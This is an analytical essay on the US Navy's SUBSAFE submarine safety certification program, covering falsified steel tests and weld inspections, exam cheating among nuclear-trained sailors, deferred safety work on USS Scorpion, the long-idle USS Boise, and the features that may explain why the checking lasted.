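Inspectors at a submarine shipyard skipped checks, and a supplier's laboratory director falsified test results for 32 years. The whole SUBSAFE program also became lax about twenty years after the Thresher sank, though in that case the Navy went looking for the problem.

### The drift of the 1980s

In 1984 NAVSEA ordered an evaluation of the whole program to see whether people were still following the rules strictly enough. The safety office, created the next year, began auditing submarines before their sea trials and found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary. Some SUBSAFE components had also broken down. Sullivan named no shipyard or part when he described these events to Congress, so it is hard to judge how serious the problems were.

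The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a senior review group of people experienced in submarine research, design, construction, testing and maintenance. From 1986 to 1988 the group reviewed submarine facilities in depth, alongside the safety office's audits. It found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and a lax attitude to parts of the submarines' configuration. People were also beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements.

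The Thresher court had made the same complaint about Portsmouth in 1963. By the 1980s the attitude had come back, even though the Navy had a manual, re-entry control, periodic inspections and two decades of audits. No certified submarine had sunk, so the problem could not be seen in the loss record.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, when the evaluation was already under way and the safety office was four months old. Sullivan says the accident "added impetus" to the reform. This was probably because NASA had also had a long run of successful flights, so anyone at a shipyard who argued that the submarines were fine because nothing had gone wrong now had to explain why the same argument had failed at NASA. NASA's timeline of SUBSAFE shows that NAVSEA used Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor disaster that April to refocus the program.

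The Navy began revising the SUBSAFE manual in 1986. It concluded from the reviews that safety and quality offices need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure to do their jobs. By 2002, its annual training covered the Challenger disaster and a 1988 fire aboard the submarine USS Bonefish as well as the loss of Thresher.

This is the best evidence that SUBSAFE can correct itself. Officials suspected a decline, looked for it, and acted before it sank a submarine. But they were dealing with carelessness, which leaves traces such as missing forms and parts that don't match the drawings. None of these reforms stopped a metallurgist in Tacoma, Washington, who began falsifying steel tests in 1985, the year NAVSEA created the safety office.

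### The steel tests in Tacoma

Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry that Bradken bought in 2008. The foundry was the Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings, which both submarine builders used in hulls. The Navy required tests of the steel's strength and toughness to make sure it wouldn't fail in circumstances such as a collision. When steel failed a test, Thomas changed the results. Fox News' *Metallurgist Elaine Thomas pleads guilty to fraud after falsifying steel-test results*, citing her plea agreement, says she did this for at least 240 productions of steel between 1985 and 2017, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy.

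An auditor who traced one of these castings back to its toughness tests would have found results from the right laboratory on file. Evidently nobody outside the laboratory repeated the tests often enough to notice that the results were false.

Catching the false results would not have taken many retests. If the results for half the productions were false, retesting five productions at random would have had a 97% chance of including at least one with a false result. The buyer would have had to cut and break its own samples, since a foundry willing to change a number might also supply a better piece of metal. The extra work would have been inconvenient, but minor compared with what followed.

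In May 2017 a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered test cards. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies, then misleadingly suggested that they weren't fraud. The company admitted that its misleading statements hindered the Navy's investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Court filings contain no evidence that Bradken's managers had known about the alterations before May 2017. The company installed a laboratory information system with anti-fraud controls, created jobs to oversee testing, and agreed to publish an account of its mistakes in a trade magazine.

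The Navy had to assess 30 submarines. By February 2022 it had spent nearly $14 million, including 50,000 hours of engineering work, according to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). That was about $3 million more than Bradken had paid to settle the case, and the Navy still had to monitor some parts that stayed in service. Thomas received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine.

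The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego" because Thomas thought she knew better than the people who set the standards. In SUBSAFE's terms, she secretly granted herself more than 240 waivers. If she had asked, the technical authority might have approved some of them, since the Navy later decided it could keep using the submarines. The authority would also have known which submarines had weaker steel and could have limited what they did.

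### Weld inspections at Newport News

Robert Ruks faked weld inspections for about two years at Newport News, the Virginia shipyard that builds submarines and aircraft carriers. He did this even though a weld inspection should be harder to fake than a toughness test, because the weld is still there for someone else to inspect. Ruks was a non-destructive testing inspector, so his signature certified that a weld had no unacceptable flaws.

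Defense Industry Daily's *NGC, GD Inspection Failures Call Ships Into Question* reports that in May 2009 a fellow inspector complained that Ruks was signing for welds he hadn't inspected. Ruks admitted to his supervisors that he had falsely certified three welds on a submarine. When naval investigators questioned him eight days later, he lied about how many other welds he had falsely certified.

PortNews, drawing on court documents, reports that he had certified about 9,506 weld inspections on as many as six submarines. He may have carried out many of them properly, but the yard could no longer rely on his certifications and had to inspect every weld again. This took 18,906 hours and cost about $654,000, according to the Justice Department's *Former Shipyard Worker Pleads Guilty to Making False Statements* (2011). The inspectors found a defective pipe joint, a critical SUBSAFE weld.

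The Maritime Executive's *Former Shipyard Inspector Sentenced 3 Years in Prison for False Inspections* (2011) gives a higher count of 14 defective structural welds and two defective pipe welds. Even by that count, fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the welds Ruks certified were bad. The welders had evidently done good work, so Ruks could skip inspections without anything obvious going wrong. He was sentenced to 37 months in prison.

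The yard could at least find his welds, because the shipbuilders' tracking system showed which ones he had handled. A Virginia-class submarine can have up to 300,000 welds, so without those records the yard would have had to inspect far more of them or guess which were his.

After Ruks went to prison, Joseph Powell, who did the same job at the same yard, falsely certified welds from about December 2015 to June 2016. The yard received information about one suspicious weld and checked others he had signed for. Some weren't in a fit condition to inspect. They had no inspector's marks and no trace of the powder the test leaves behind. The Justice Department's *Former NNS Inspector Plead Guilty to Falsely Certifying Welds* says that re-inspection found defects needing repair and puts the loss to the government at about $43,500.

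The yard caught Powell after about six months, compared with two years for Ruks. That could mean supervision had improved, but two cases are too few to tell. The missing powder suggests that a supervisor could check an inspection quickly by walking past soon afterward and looking for powder, without repeating the test.

In September 2024 the yard announced another problem, this time with the welding itself. Fabey's *HII acknowledges welding shortcuts on carriers and submarines as lawmakers investigate* quotes the yard's spokesman as saying that some welders "knowingly circumvented certain welding procedures", with no sign of malicious intent. Other shipbuilders had reported the welders, and the company then informed the Navy and the Justice Department, according to Chesapeake Bay Magazine's *Faulty Welding Found on Newport News Shipbuilding Submarines, Aircraft Carriers*.

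*Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard* (2024) reports that the Navy identified 26 affected ships, three of them in service. One of the three was the submarine USS Hyman G. Rickover. According to Air Force Times (2024), NAVSEA concluded that the bad welds on the ships in service weren't on components that affected safety or operation. If so, this wasn't a SUBSAFE failure. But it was the third time in fifteen years that people at the Newport News yard had knowingly broken the rules on welds or weld inspections, and each time the yard seems to have learned of it from a tip.

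### False records from the crews

Crews have also faked checks that Naval Reactors requires. The Associated Press (2007) reported that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped daily analyses of the reactor's water for over a month and falsified records to hide it. The water has to stay very pure because the wrong chemistry can damage metal parts. Other members of Hampton's squadron found the gap during a routine examination, according to HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks*.

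According to Fox News, the full investigation found false chemistry records going back to November 2006, though the reactor core was undamaged. It also found dozens of other integrity violations, including officers allegedly falsifying exam scores or receiving answers in advance. The Navy disciplined 11 people and dismissed the captain and the chief engineer.

Rear Admiral Joe Walsh, who commanded the Pacific submarine force, wrote that the captain had "set unachievable standards for his crew, was intolerant of failure and publicly berated personnel". *USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008), a blog post by a former submarine engineer officer, quotes these words from press coverage. The blogger thought some of the findings were unfair. He wrote that on most submarines it's almost impossible to give senior people a requalification exam they haven't helped prepare or review.

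A sailor who passes a leaked exam is, in effect, falsely certified. In November 2010 the Navy learned that a junior officer on USS Memphis had an answer key in his email. Sailors there had received answers by email and taken tests without a proctor. The Navy punished 13 of them and removed the captain, though it didn't accuse him of cheating. Some sailors cheated in response to a bad exam, whose questions didn't match the expected answers. The Associated Press reports that five of eight sailors stopped using the answer keys once the problems were fixed.

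Three former officers told the Associated Press that such shortcuts were common on other submarines. One of them, Christopher Brownfield, called cheating on his own boat "almost universal". The Navy denied this, and an official inquiry into the wider claim recommended closing the case as unsubstantiated, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*. A spokesman for Naval Reactors said that only one or two cheating cases a year led to anyone losing their nuclear qualification, in a force of 16,000.

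When he gave that figure, instructors at Naval Reactors' own training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been cheating for years. Before 2007, somebody had taken a master file of tests from a Navy computer, with answers to all 600 questions in the five versions of the exam for engineering watch supervisors. Sailors shared it by private email, disc and thumb drive, along with a code that showed which version they would get. *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that the five versions came up in a predictable order and that the questions had barely changed since 2004, although the rules required frequent changes.

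An auditor could have discovered the unchanged exam questions by comparing two old papers, even without catching anyone cheating. The scheme ended in February 2014, when a sailor reported it. He had hesitated because he thought so many people were involved, but reading about Air Force officers who had cheated on exams at a nuclear missile base made him more worried about getting caught.

Investigators found that 32 people aboard the training ship knew about the cheating, and seven of them said they had kept quiet for fear of repercussions, according to *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014). The Navy conducted more than 950 interviews. It first implicated 78 sailors but later exonerated 32, expelled 34 and suspended the punishment of two. The other ten were still under criminal investigation in August 2014.

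The director, Admiral John Richardson, said there was "never any question" that the reactors were running safely. He was probably right, since instructors also had to pass other tests and work under supervision. But some of these instructors, who taught new operators, had accepted the use of a stolen file to meet a written requirement.

### What exposed the cases

| Case | What was false | How long | Who missed it | What exposed it | Follow-up and cost | Punishment |
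|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradken foundry | Steel test results | 1985–2017 | Foundry managers, shipbuilders, Navy | Laboratory employee | 30 submarines assessed; nearly $14 million by 2022 | Director: 30 months in prison and a fine; company: $10.9 million |
| Ruks, Newport News | Weld inspections | 2007–2009 | Yard supervisors | Fellow inspector | All his welds re-inspected; $654,000 | 37 months in prison |
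| Powell, Newport News | Weld inspections | About six months, 2015–16 | Yard supervisors | Information given to the yard | Welds re-inspected and repairs needed; $43,500 loss | Pleaded guilty in 2019 |
| Welders, Newport News | Compliance with welding procedures | Unclear | Yard supervisors | Fellow shipbuilders | 26 ships identified; cost unclear | Unclear |
| USS Hampton | Reactor water records and exams | Chemistry: November 2006 to autumn 2007 | Captain | Squadron examination | No damage to reactor core | 11 disciplined; captain and chief engineer dismissed |
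| USS Memphis | Qualification exams | Unclear | Captain | Answer key in an email | Proctors recommended for all such exams | 13 punished; captain removed |
| Charleston | Instructors' exams | At least seven years | Exam officials and commanders | Fellow sailor | Over 950 interviews; tighter exam security | 34 expelled; 10 under criminal investigation in 2014 |

Colleagues exposed four of the seven cases, and perhaps also Powell's. A routine examination exposed only Hampton's. This count probably understates what audits do, because an auditor who finds a doubtful signature may get it corrected without a court case. It also omits undiscovered frauds. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a colleague can see that an inspector never went near the weld, while an auditor usually arrives later and sees a completed form.

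Cheating lasted longest where the people who could see it had little reason to report it. Thomas ran the laboratory, so the people best placed to notice worked for her. At Charleston, many of those who knew were also cheating. Ruks, by contrast, worked beside another inspector who had done nothing wrong and had no reason to protect him.

How long a fraud lasts matters as much as how often one starts. Suppose that every ten years another supplier began faking tests, and each went undetected for 32 years. On average, about three would be faking tests at any time. If occasional retests caught each one within two years, the average would fall to 0.2, even if suppliers were no more honest.

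Harsh standards can also produce false records. Hampton's crew had a captain who wouldn't tolerate failure, and Memphis's crew had exams with faulty questions. NASA's team listed "clearly documented and achievable" requirements among SUBSAFE's strengths, and "achievable" may be the more important word, because if an honest person can't pass a check, the program will end up relying on people who are willing to cheat.

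### Did design margins cover for the missing evidence?

None of these cases is known to have caused a serious accident. Submarines are built stronger than they need to be, and most of the work behind the false certificates was sound. The shipbuilders made this argument about earlier welding errors, found on Virginia-class submarines in 2007. They concluded in an April 2008 report that the welds were unlikely to fail and that a failing weld "would leak but not break", giving the crew time to respond. The Navy approved the report that August, after what it described as a 16-month review, according to Defense Industry Daily. The shipbuilders' reasoning is plausible for those welds, but it doesn't automatically apply to the ones Ruks failed to inspect.

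The steel is more worrying because the Navy sets its toughness requirement partly for collisions and combat, which most submarines never experience. Thirty submarines can therefore operate for decades with substandard castings without anyone learning whether the castings would hold in those conditions. Each false result also hides a loss of safety margin from the engineers, who may be counting on that margin when they approve a waiver or extend an inspection interval.

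Margins may even encourage cheating. Someone who skips a hundred inspections and sees no accident can easily conclude that the inspections were unnecessary.

### Two ways to read the failures

An optimist would point out that the Navy eventually discovered these frauds, identified the affected ships and punished people. The 1980s review and the re-inspection of Ruks's welds support this view. Good records let the yard trace Ruks's work through several ships, which few organisations could do, and a junior employee or a fellow inspector was willing to speak up.

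A pessimist would reply that a certificate should be reliable before anyone confesses. The certificates for about half of the Tacoma foundry's Navy steel were unreliable for 32 years. During that time, the Navy went through its major review of the 1980s, and a NASA team visited and praised the Navy's verification.

The pessimist is more persuasive about whether faked checks get discovered, and the optimist about what happens afterwards. SUBSAFE's records are very good at showing who did a job and which other jobs that person did. They are much weaker evidence that a test gave the recorded result, especially if one person controls both the test and the record and nobody else repeats the test. A weld inspection that several people can see and anyone can repeat deserves more trust than a number from a supplier's laboratory.

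Suppliers are still a weak point. In August 2026, a Massachusetts wire manufacturer agreed to pay about $1 million to settle allegations that it had failed to perform required tests on products for the Navy over ten years (Lotshaw 2026, *Contractor Will Pay $1M To Settle Claims Over Testing Lapses*). The products may not have been for submarines, but the case suggests that a customer can go ten years without noticing that a required test isn't being done.

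## What gave way when certification conflicted with schedules and budgets?

A manager can avoid an expensive check without faking it by getting it officially postponed. In the 1960s the Navy postponed much of SUBSAFE's work on USS Scorpion, an attack submarine that sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Half a century later, the Navy kept another attack submarine, USS Boise, in port for years because it had lost its permission to dive. Both submarines needed more shipyard time than the yards could provide.

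### Scorpion's postponed safety work

The fleet-wide depth limits of 1963 restricted Scorpion to 500 feet instead of 700. A depth limit takes effect at once and reduces the fleet's performance without requiring spending, but the repairs needed to lift it were slow and expensive. Mark Bradley, who worked for Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, described the repairs in a 1998 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Workers had to inspect piping and reweld doubtful joints on more than 80 submarines. The Navy also wanted faster systems for blowing the ballast tanks, and emergency valves that could shut out seawater from several places.

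Scorpion was in the Charleston shipyard for its first full overhaul from June 1963 to April 1964, and the orders for the new safety work arrived when the job was nearly finished. The yard inspected the hull and replaced many welds, but it had no authority to install the shutoff valves. It built an interim emergency blow system, but headquarters judged the system unsuitable and ordered the yard to disconnect it. The Navy put off both the valves and the blow system until the next overhaul.

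By the time of that overhaul, the Navy was worried about how long submarines spent in dock. A study found that the average submarine spent about 40% of its time in overhaul. In March 1966 the commander of Scorpion's squadron called the delays "a source of acute political embarrassment" in a memo to Vice Admiral Arnold Schade, who commanded the Atlantic submarine force when Scorpion sank. The squadron commander blamed a shortage of skilled workers, late orders for materials and the large amount of SUBSAFE work. He also warned that Scorpion's next overhaul would be the longest yet.

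The Navy chose Scorpion to try out "Reduced Availability", a new approach of shorter, cheaper and more frequent overhauls. It deferred SUBSAFE work to cut the time submarines spent out of service and to free the yards to finish new ones, according to an internal report quoted in *Submiss*, the Congressional Record version of Bradley's (1999) article.

Scorpion's overhaul lasted from February to October 1967 and cost $3.2 million, while a standard overhaul took almost two years and cost more than $20 million. Refuelling and altering the reactor cost $2.3 million, which left $900,000 for the rest of the submarine. The yard had so many workers on another submarine, USS Skate, that a maintenance ship and Scorpion's own crew did most of the work. The Navy's official history, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)*, calls this "another extended overhaul" and dates its end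 to February 1968, although the same passage describes Scorpion training at sea from October.

When Scorpion left for the Mediterranean that February, it had 109 unfilled work orders. It still had no working emergency blow system and none of the new shutoff valves. Leaking valves restricted it to 300 feet. In March its captain requested emergency repairs and warned that waiting another year could "seriously jeopardize" the submarine's condition. A Navy memo in April gave 1974 as the expected date for full certification, ten years after Scorpion had left Charleston.

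This was open Navy policy, which the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Thomas Moorer, explained in a letter to a congressman in September 1967. If urgent commitments left no time for all the safety work, the Navy would do a minimum set and certify the submarine for a shallower depth. The written requirements stayed as strict as ever, but the Navy kept postponing the date by which Scorpion had to meet them, each time for a plausible reason.

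### Would certification have saved Scorpion?

Sullivan told Congress that the evidence indicated Scorpion sank for reasons SUBSAFE would not have mitigated, and Lloyd told NASA managers the same. The court of inquiry had also concluded in 1968 that the missing safety work played no part in the loss. It rated Scorpion's ability to overcome flooding as "excellent", which is hard to reconcile with the submarine's disconnected emergency blow system.

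Whether the Navy is right depends on what sank Scorpion, which the court twice failed to establish. John Craven, who led the court's technical advisers, thought one of Scorpion's own torpedoes had exploded inside the hull. A group of Navy structural experts disagreed because photographs of the wreck showed no torpedo damage. In 1970 they named a battery explosion as the most likely cause, and they kept that view after reviewing new photographs in 1987. *Why the Scorpion Was Lost* (2018), published by IUSSCAA, an association of people who worked on the Navy's underwater listening network, also blames the battery. It calculates that exploding hydrogen produced several times the pressure needed to kill everyone forward of the reactor compartment. SUBSAFE covers neither torpedoes nor batteries, and if an explosion had already killed the crew, they could not have used a better blow system.

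Schade suspected instead that the flooding came through the trash disposal unit, which was connected to the sea by a tunnel 10½ inches wide. A former second-in-command of Scorpion agreed, and said the unit had caused flooding before. One of the unfilled work orders was for a new latch on it. If Schade was right, SUBSAFE was directly relevant, because its auditors now treat the unit as a critical component.

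The captain in charge of Scorpion's squadron told the court that the missing emergency system didn't matter, because the other blow systems were more than adequate at the depths allowed. A depth limit does help with small leaks, but it gives little protection against large ones. At 300 feet, a given amount of compressed air pushes out about twice as much water as at 700, and less water comes in through the same hole. But flow increases with the area of the hole and only with the square root of the depth. The Thresher court calculated that a two-inch hole lets in 7.9 tons a minute at 700 feet. Scaling from that figure, a fully open 10½-inch tunnel would let in about 64 tons a minute at only 60 feet.

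The Navy is probably right that SUBSAFE would have made no difference, because the physical evidence fits a battery explosion better than the alternatives. The structural experts saw no sign of massive flooding in the photographs, and thought the operations compartment was not completely flooded when Scorpion passed its crush depth. But they also thought that even minor flooding could have started the chain of events, so the Navy is more confident in its claim than the evidence allows.

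Bradley goes too far the other way when he treats the neglected safety work as the likely cause of Scorpion's sinking. In a letter reprinted in the Naval Submarine League's *Re* (1998), a former officer who served on Scorpion for 54 months accused him of speculating and relying on questionable secondary sources. That criticism applies somewhat to his theory of the sinking, but much less to his account of the postponements, which quotes dated Navy memos and letters.

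After Scorpion sank, the Navy quietly dropped Reduced Availability. In 1995 NAVSEA said it had no record of any such program.

### Fewer submarines to build

Submarine production fell from about five a year to one every two years after the Cold War. In June 2000, the chairman of a House Armed Services subcommittee said that the country had built exactly five submarines in 11 years (*Hearings on National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001*, 2000). He must have meant new orders, since the Navy was still commissioning Los Angeles-class submarines in 1996.

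When orders collapse, checking looks more expensive. If an office that audits suppliers costs the same each year and the yards build a tenth as many submarines, each submarine carries ten times as much of that cost. The safety office's veto over certification helped it through this period, and NASA called it "relatively immune to budget pressures". "Relatively" is sensible, because a veto protects an office better against abolition than against losing a few auditors each year. There doesn't seem to be a published headcount that would show whether the office lost auditors this way.

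More is known about NAVSEA's engineers, because the cuts clearly did reach them. Many left when the government closed four naval shipyards, and by 1998 NAVSEA was losing about 750 engineers a year through retirement and resignation. It responded by identifying three core functions it could not give up, which included setting technical standards and certifying finished products. It then got permission to employ more engineers than it strictly needed, so that new graduates could learn from experienced staff before those staff retired. By 2002 it had hired 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of 300.

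This was expensive in the short run because NAVSEA sometimes paid two people to do one job. But technical authority depends on someone understanding why a requirement exists, and a new graduate can't learn that from an engineer who has already left. Even so, 300 extra people couldn't immediately replace the experience of those who had gone.

The cuts strained the fleet in other ways. The number of attack submarines had fallen from a Cold War peak of 99 to 56, while demand for them stayed high. Rear Admiral Albert Konetzni, who commanded the Pacific submarines, told the hearing that deployed submarines were supposed to spend 65% of their time operating, but most were above 80% and two had reached 90%. They were meant to get 28% of a six-month deployment, or about 51 days, for maintenance, and he said they were "lucky to get half of that".

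Konetzni was asking Congress for more submarines, so he had a reason to emphasize the strain. He did not say that anyone had skipped a SUBSAFE inspection. His figures suggest that the Navy was squeezing ordinary maintenance, which has no equivalent of the rule that an uncertified submarine can't dive. The Navy's maintenance planners made the same distinction. According to NASA, they helped the fleet find work it could reduce or defer to meet a budget or schedule, as long as the submarine still met its safety requirements.

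### USS Boise

The attack submarine USS Boise joined the fleet in November 1992. It returned from a deployment in January 2015 and never went to sea again. TWZ's *Navy Calls It Quits On Attack Submarine USS Boise's Never Ending Overhaul* says the Navy originally planned to overhaul it in 2013 but kept postponing the work, mainly because no yard had room. By 2016 Boise was unfit for normal operations, and in 2017 it lost its permission to dive.

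Army Recognition's *US Navy drops USS Boise as overhaul delivers 3 missions versus 15* identifies the certification Boise lost as SUBSAFE. Other outlets refer only to "dive certification". Boise most likely lost it because its periodic inspections were overdue, since some of them need a shipyard.

Boise then waited for a dock. The Navy gave priority to ballistic missile submarines and aircraft carriers, then to attack submarines, according to The Maritime Executive's *USN Gives Up on Long-Delayed Overhaul of Sub USS Boise* (2026). It turned to private yards for help with five attack submarines and moved Boise to one of those yards, Newport News, in 2018. Boise went into dry dock for limited maintenance in 2021. The Navy awarded the $1.2 billion contract for the full overhaul in 2024, seven years after the submarine lost its permission to dive, and did not expect it back until 2029.

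On 10 April 2026 the Navy ended its overhaul of the submarine USS Boise. Navy Secretary John Phelan said the work had already cost almost $800 million and was 22% complete (Talcott, 2026, *Navy takes nuclear-powered sub offline after $800 million cost run-up*). Finishing it would have cost another $1.9 billion, according to *US Navy ends USS Boise submarine overhaul after price tag soars* (Ceder, 2026). That implies a total of about $2.7 billion, although The Maritime Executive puts the whole budget at between $1.6 billion and $1.9 billion.

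Phelan argued that Boise would cost 65% as much as a new Virginia-class submarine but give only 20% of the service life. On those figures, each year of service from Boise would cost more than three times as much as a year from a new submarine. If the 65% includes the $800 million already spent, he overstated the difference, because the Navy couldn't get that money back by stopping. Counting only the remaining $1.9 billion, a year from Boise would still cost about 2.3 times as much. Giving up was probably the right decision by 2026, but the Navy had made an expensive mistake by letting the submarine wait so long that its remaining life was no longer worth paying for.

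Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, had told senators in July 2025 that Boise's delays were "a dagger in my heart as a submarine officer". After the announcement, Breaking Defense reported that it was unclear when work to inactivate Boise would begin. By then the submarine had spent about a third of its time since commissioning without going to sea.

In 1967 the Navy didn't have enough shipyard workers, so it shortened Scorpion's overhaul and sent it back to sea. When it again lacked shipyard capacity in 2017, it let the attack submarine Boise sit beside a pier. This is good evidence that SUBSAFE had become much harder to postpone, but it doesn't prove that the rule would hold under any pressure. The Navy could manage without Boise in 2017, whereas in 1967 it was supporting a war in Vietnam and competing with a large Soviet fleet. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to keep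 a submarine in port when a war might depend on it.

### How a backlog grows

A submarine can lose its permission to dive even when everyone follows the rules, because its inspections continue to fall due while it waits for an overhaul. Suppose a shipyard has two docks and one submarine falls due for overhaul each year. If each overhaul takes 24 months, the yard keeps up. If each takes 36 months, it finishes only two submarines every three years, and after six years two more are waiting. Real overhauls now often take between 24 and 36 months, so a yard that was keeping up can start to fall behind without any major failure.

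New construction competes with these repairs for workers. The U.S. Navy's *Navy announces inactivation of USS Boise (SSN 764)* (2026) says ending the overhaul will free skilled workers for new Virginia-class and Columbia-class submarines. The Navy is trying to deliver the Columbia class, which will carry ballistic missiles, by 2028. Fabey notes in *USS Boise inactivation highlights continued submarine maintenance challenges* that officials also want more building capacity to meet international agreements. The most important of these is presumably AUKUS, under which the United States plans to sell Virginia-class submarines to Australia.

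Submarine repairs continue to slip. The Navy hoped to have the badly damaged USS Connecticut back in 2025, then in 2026, and now expects it in 2027 (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Heavily Damaged Submarine USS Connecticut Now Won't Return To Service Until 2027*). The Navy is already planning for the submarine's retirement. Connecticut is out of service because of damage rather than overdue inspections, but repairing it takes the same kind of scarce labour.

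### Extensions, waivers and disregard

Saying that a safety rule "gave way" could mean several things, with very different implications for safety. Engineers may have lengthened an inspection interval because they had evidence that the longer interval was safe. The technical authority may have granted a waiver, perhaps with limits on what the submarine could do. Or people may have ignored the rule.

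The Navy has clearly lengthened maintenance intervals based on its reliability data. But NASA describes this work without naming any SUBSAFE inspection that became less frequent, so it is unclear how far the practice extends to the most critical parts.

A list of passed inspections is not enough to justify a longer interval between inspections. Suppose crews inspect a type of valve seal every four years, and someone proposes making it six because 200 seals have all passed. If a typical seal uses up 20% of its permitted wear each year, it will pass at four years with 80% gone and be worn out at five. Engineers therefore need to measure how much the seals have worn, or inspect some that have already run for longer. The Queenfish case in 1969 showed that a request for more time can be useful if somebody has to produce evidence before getting it.

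Moorer's policy of certifying a submarine for a shallower depth is the best public example of relaxing the rules in exchange for operating limits. Scorpion shows the risk of this approach. The limit was reasonable as a temporary measure, but a submarine with a depth limit can still go on missions, which makes it easier to keep postponing the repair. A waiver is safer if it expires on a fixed date and is at least as hard to extend as it was to get. There doesn't seem to be a public record of when NAVSEA has waived an overdue inspection, though Boise's case suggests that it doesn't always do so.

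People at lower levels have simply disregarded the requirements, as when Robert Ruks signed for welds at Newport News that he had not inspected. No public case has emerged of senior officials knowingly sending a submarine to dive with a lapsed SUBSAFE certification and no waiver. This is encouraging, but much of the evidence is in files that outsiders can't see.

### Who paid for compliance?

The fleet bore most of the burden of Boise's absence. Fleet commanders went without the submarine for eleven years, and other crews had to cover Boise's missions or leave them undone. The engineers who set inspection requirements didn't lose a ship, and the safety office didn't have to explain to an admiral in the Pacific why no submarine was available.

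This division probably helps the rules survive, but it also means an engineer can keep an unnecessary inspection in force for years without having to deal with its effects on schedules or budgets. A fleet commander, who does have to deal with them, may have no way of knowing which inspections are unnecessary. The reliability data help because they give both sides something to discuss besides whose job is more important.

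The only public estimate of SUBSAFE's overall cost seems to date from the 1960s, which makes it harder to judge whether the checking is worth the money. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the Navy had spent more than $500 million on SUBSAFE by about 1967 and thought it needed at least $200 million more to certify all its submarines. Spread over 80 submarines, $700 million is just under $9 million each, or a little less than half the price of a standard overhaul. The total would be very roughly $7 billion in today's money. But this was largely the cost of repairing and improving submarines built before the program existed, so it is a poor guide to what the checking costs now.

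The current cost of checking would be hard to calculate even with full access to the accounts. The safety office's salaries are probably a small part of the total. Most of the cost comes from the hours that welders, buyers and inspectors spend making records, the higher prices suppliers charge for traceable parts, and the days a submarine spends in dock for a test. Naval Reactors publishes its budget, but that budget also covers the design of new reactors, and its engineers check work as part of almost everything they do, so the amount spent on checking is hard to separate out.

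Boise's $800 million doesn't measure what SUBSAFE costs either. A submarine of that age needed an overhaul with or without the program, and poor planning and a shortage of workers made it more expensive. SUBSAFE stopped the Navy from using the submarine while it waited. The fairest estimate of that loss would be the value of the missions Boise could have carried out safely in those years, minus the expected harm from an accident, but nobody has published either number.

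## Which features explain why the checking lasted?

The rule that kept USS Boise in port survived even though fleet commanders went without the submarine for eleven years. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, lists fifteen factors behind SUBSAFE's success, including leadership support, clear written requirements and a culture of shared responsibility. All of them may have helped, but a list drawn from one program can't show which ones mattered. Anyone hoping to copy SUBSAFE needs to know which did, because some features are much easier to copy than others.

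The more concrete candidates are:

- A submarine without a valid certificate can't dive.
- Someone other than the person with the deadline owns the requirements.
- A separate office checks compliance.
- The rules cover only a few hazards.
- The Navy keeps the evidence for the life of the submarine.
- Law and long terms in office protect the people in charge.
- People who approve the work go along on the sea trials.
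- Yearly training reminds everyone of Thresher.
- The technology changes slowly, and each submarine lasts for decades.
- The Navy is the only customer, and no rival offers it a cheaper submarine with less checking.

These are possible reasons why people kept doing the checks, which is a separate question from why no certified submarine has sunk.

### Where the two programs differ

If only one of the two programs has a feature, checking can evidently last without it. By this test, a separate checking office with a veto isn't necessary, because Naval Reactors has never had one. Different people don't need to be responsible for requirements and deadlines, since the director of Naval Reactors is responsible for both. Narrow scope isn't necessary either, because Naval Reactors covers everything about a propulsion plant from research to disposal. Nor is an eight-year term set by law, since SUBSAFE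 rests on a Navy manual and has no equivalent.

A weakness of the test is that one feature can substitute for another. Naval Reactors may manage without a separate office because its director serves for so long. SUBSAFE's managers move on sooner, so they may need a separate office to watch them. In that case, an organisation would need either a long-serving director or a separate office, but not both.

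SUBSAFE's history suggests that its office matters. For its first 22 years the program had audits but no such office. Leveson adds that before 1986 the Navy audited only individual ships, not the yards or headquarters as organisations, and people had come to assume that a follow-up audit would find nothing. The complacency of the 1980s developed during this period. The Navy then began auditing every level, including headquarters, every two years. But it also revised the manual and could point to the Challenger disaster, so we can't credit the recovery to the office alone.

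The new audits may have lasted partly because people could tolerate them. According to Leveson, a typical team has 20 to 30 members, about 80% from other SUBSAFE organisations. An auditor who writes up a yard's mistakes knows that people from that yard may later audit his own workplace. This should discourage petty findings, though it could also discourage harsh but deserved ones.

### What they have in common

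Both programs can stop a ship. A submarine can't dive without its SUBSAFE certification, and Naval Reactors approves every reactor plant and can halt unsafe work. Both also keep extensive records, but record-keeping is part of the checking, so it does little to explain why the checking lasted.

Senior people in both programs have gone on sea trials, which gives them a personal reason to care about the work. But that didn't save Thresher, which had 17 civilians aboard, and it doesn't stop managers from boarding a submarine they wrongly believe is safe.

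Both programs also train people on past disasters. Everyone at headquarters who does SUBSAFE work attends training every year, whatever their rank. Leveson writes that they watch a video about the loss of Thresher and hear about recent mistakes. Contractors hold periodic refreshers, and auditors test what people know. According to NASA, Naval Reactors uses other organisations' accidents in its training, including Challenger, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and SL-1, a small Army reactor. An organisation evidently doesn't need a disaster of its own to train this way.

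There is little direct evidence that the training works. Leveson quotes Admiral Walt Cantrell's story of sceptical NASA visitors who picked a sailor at random, asked him about SUBSAFE, and were impressed by his complete and correct description. But if only half the crew could have answered that well, the visitors would still have had an even chance of picking someone who could. People who know the rules may also break them, as the instructors who cheated at Charleston did.

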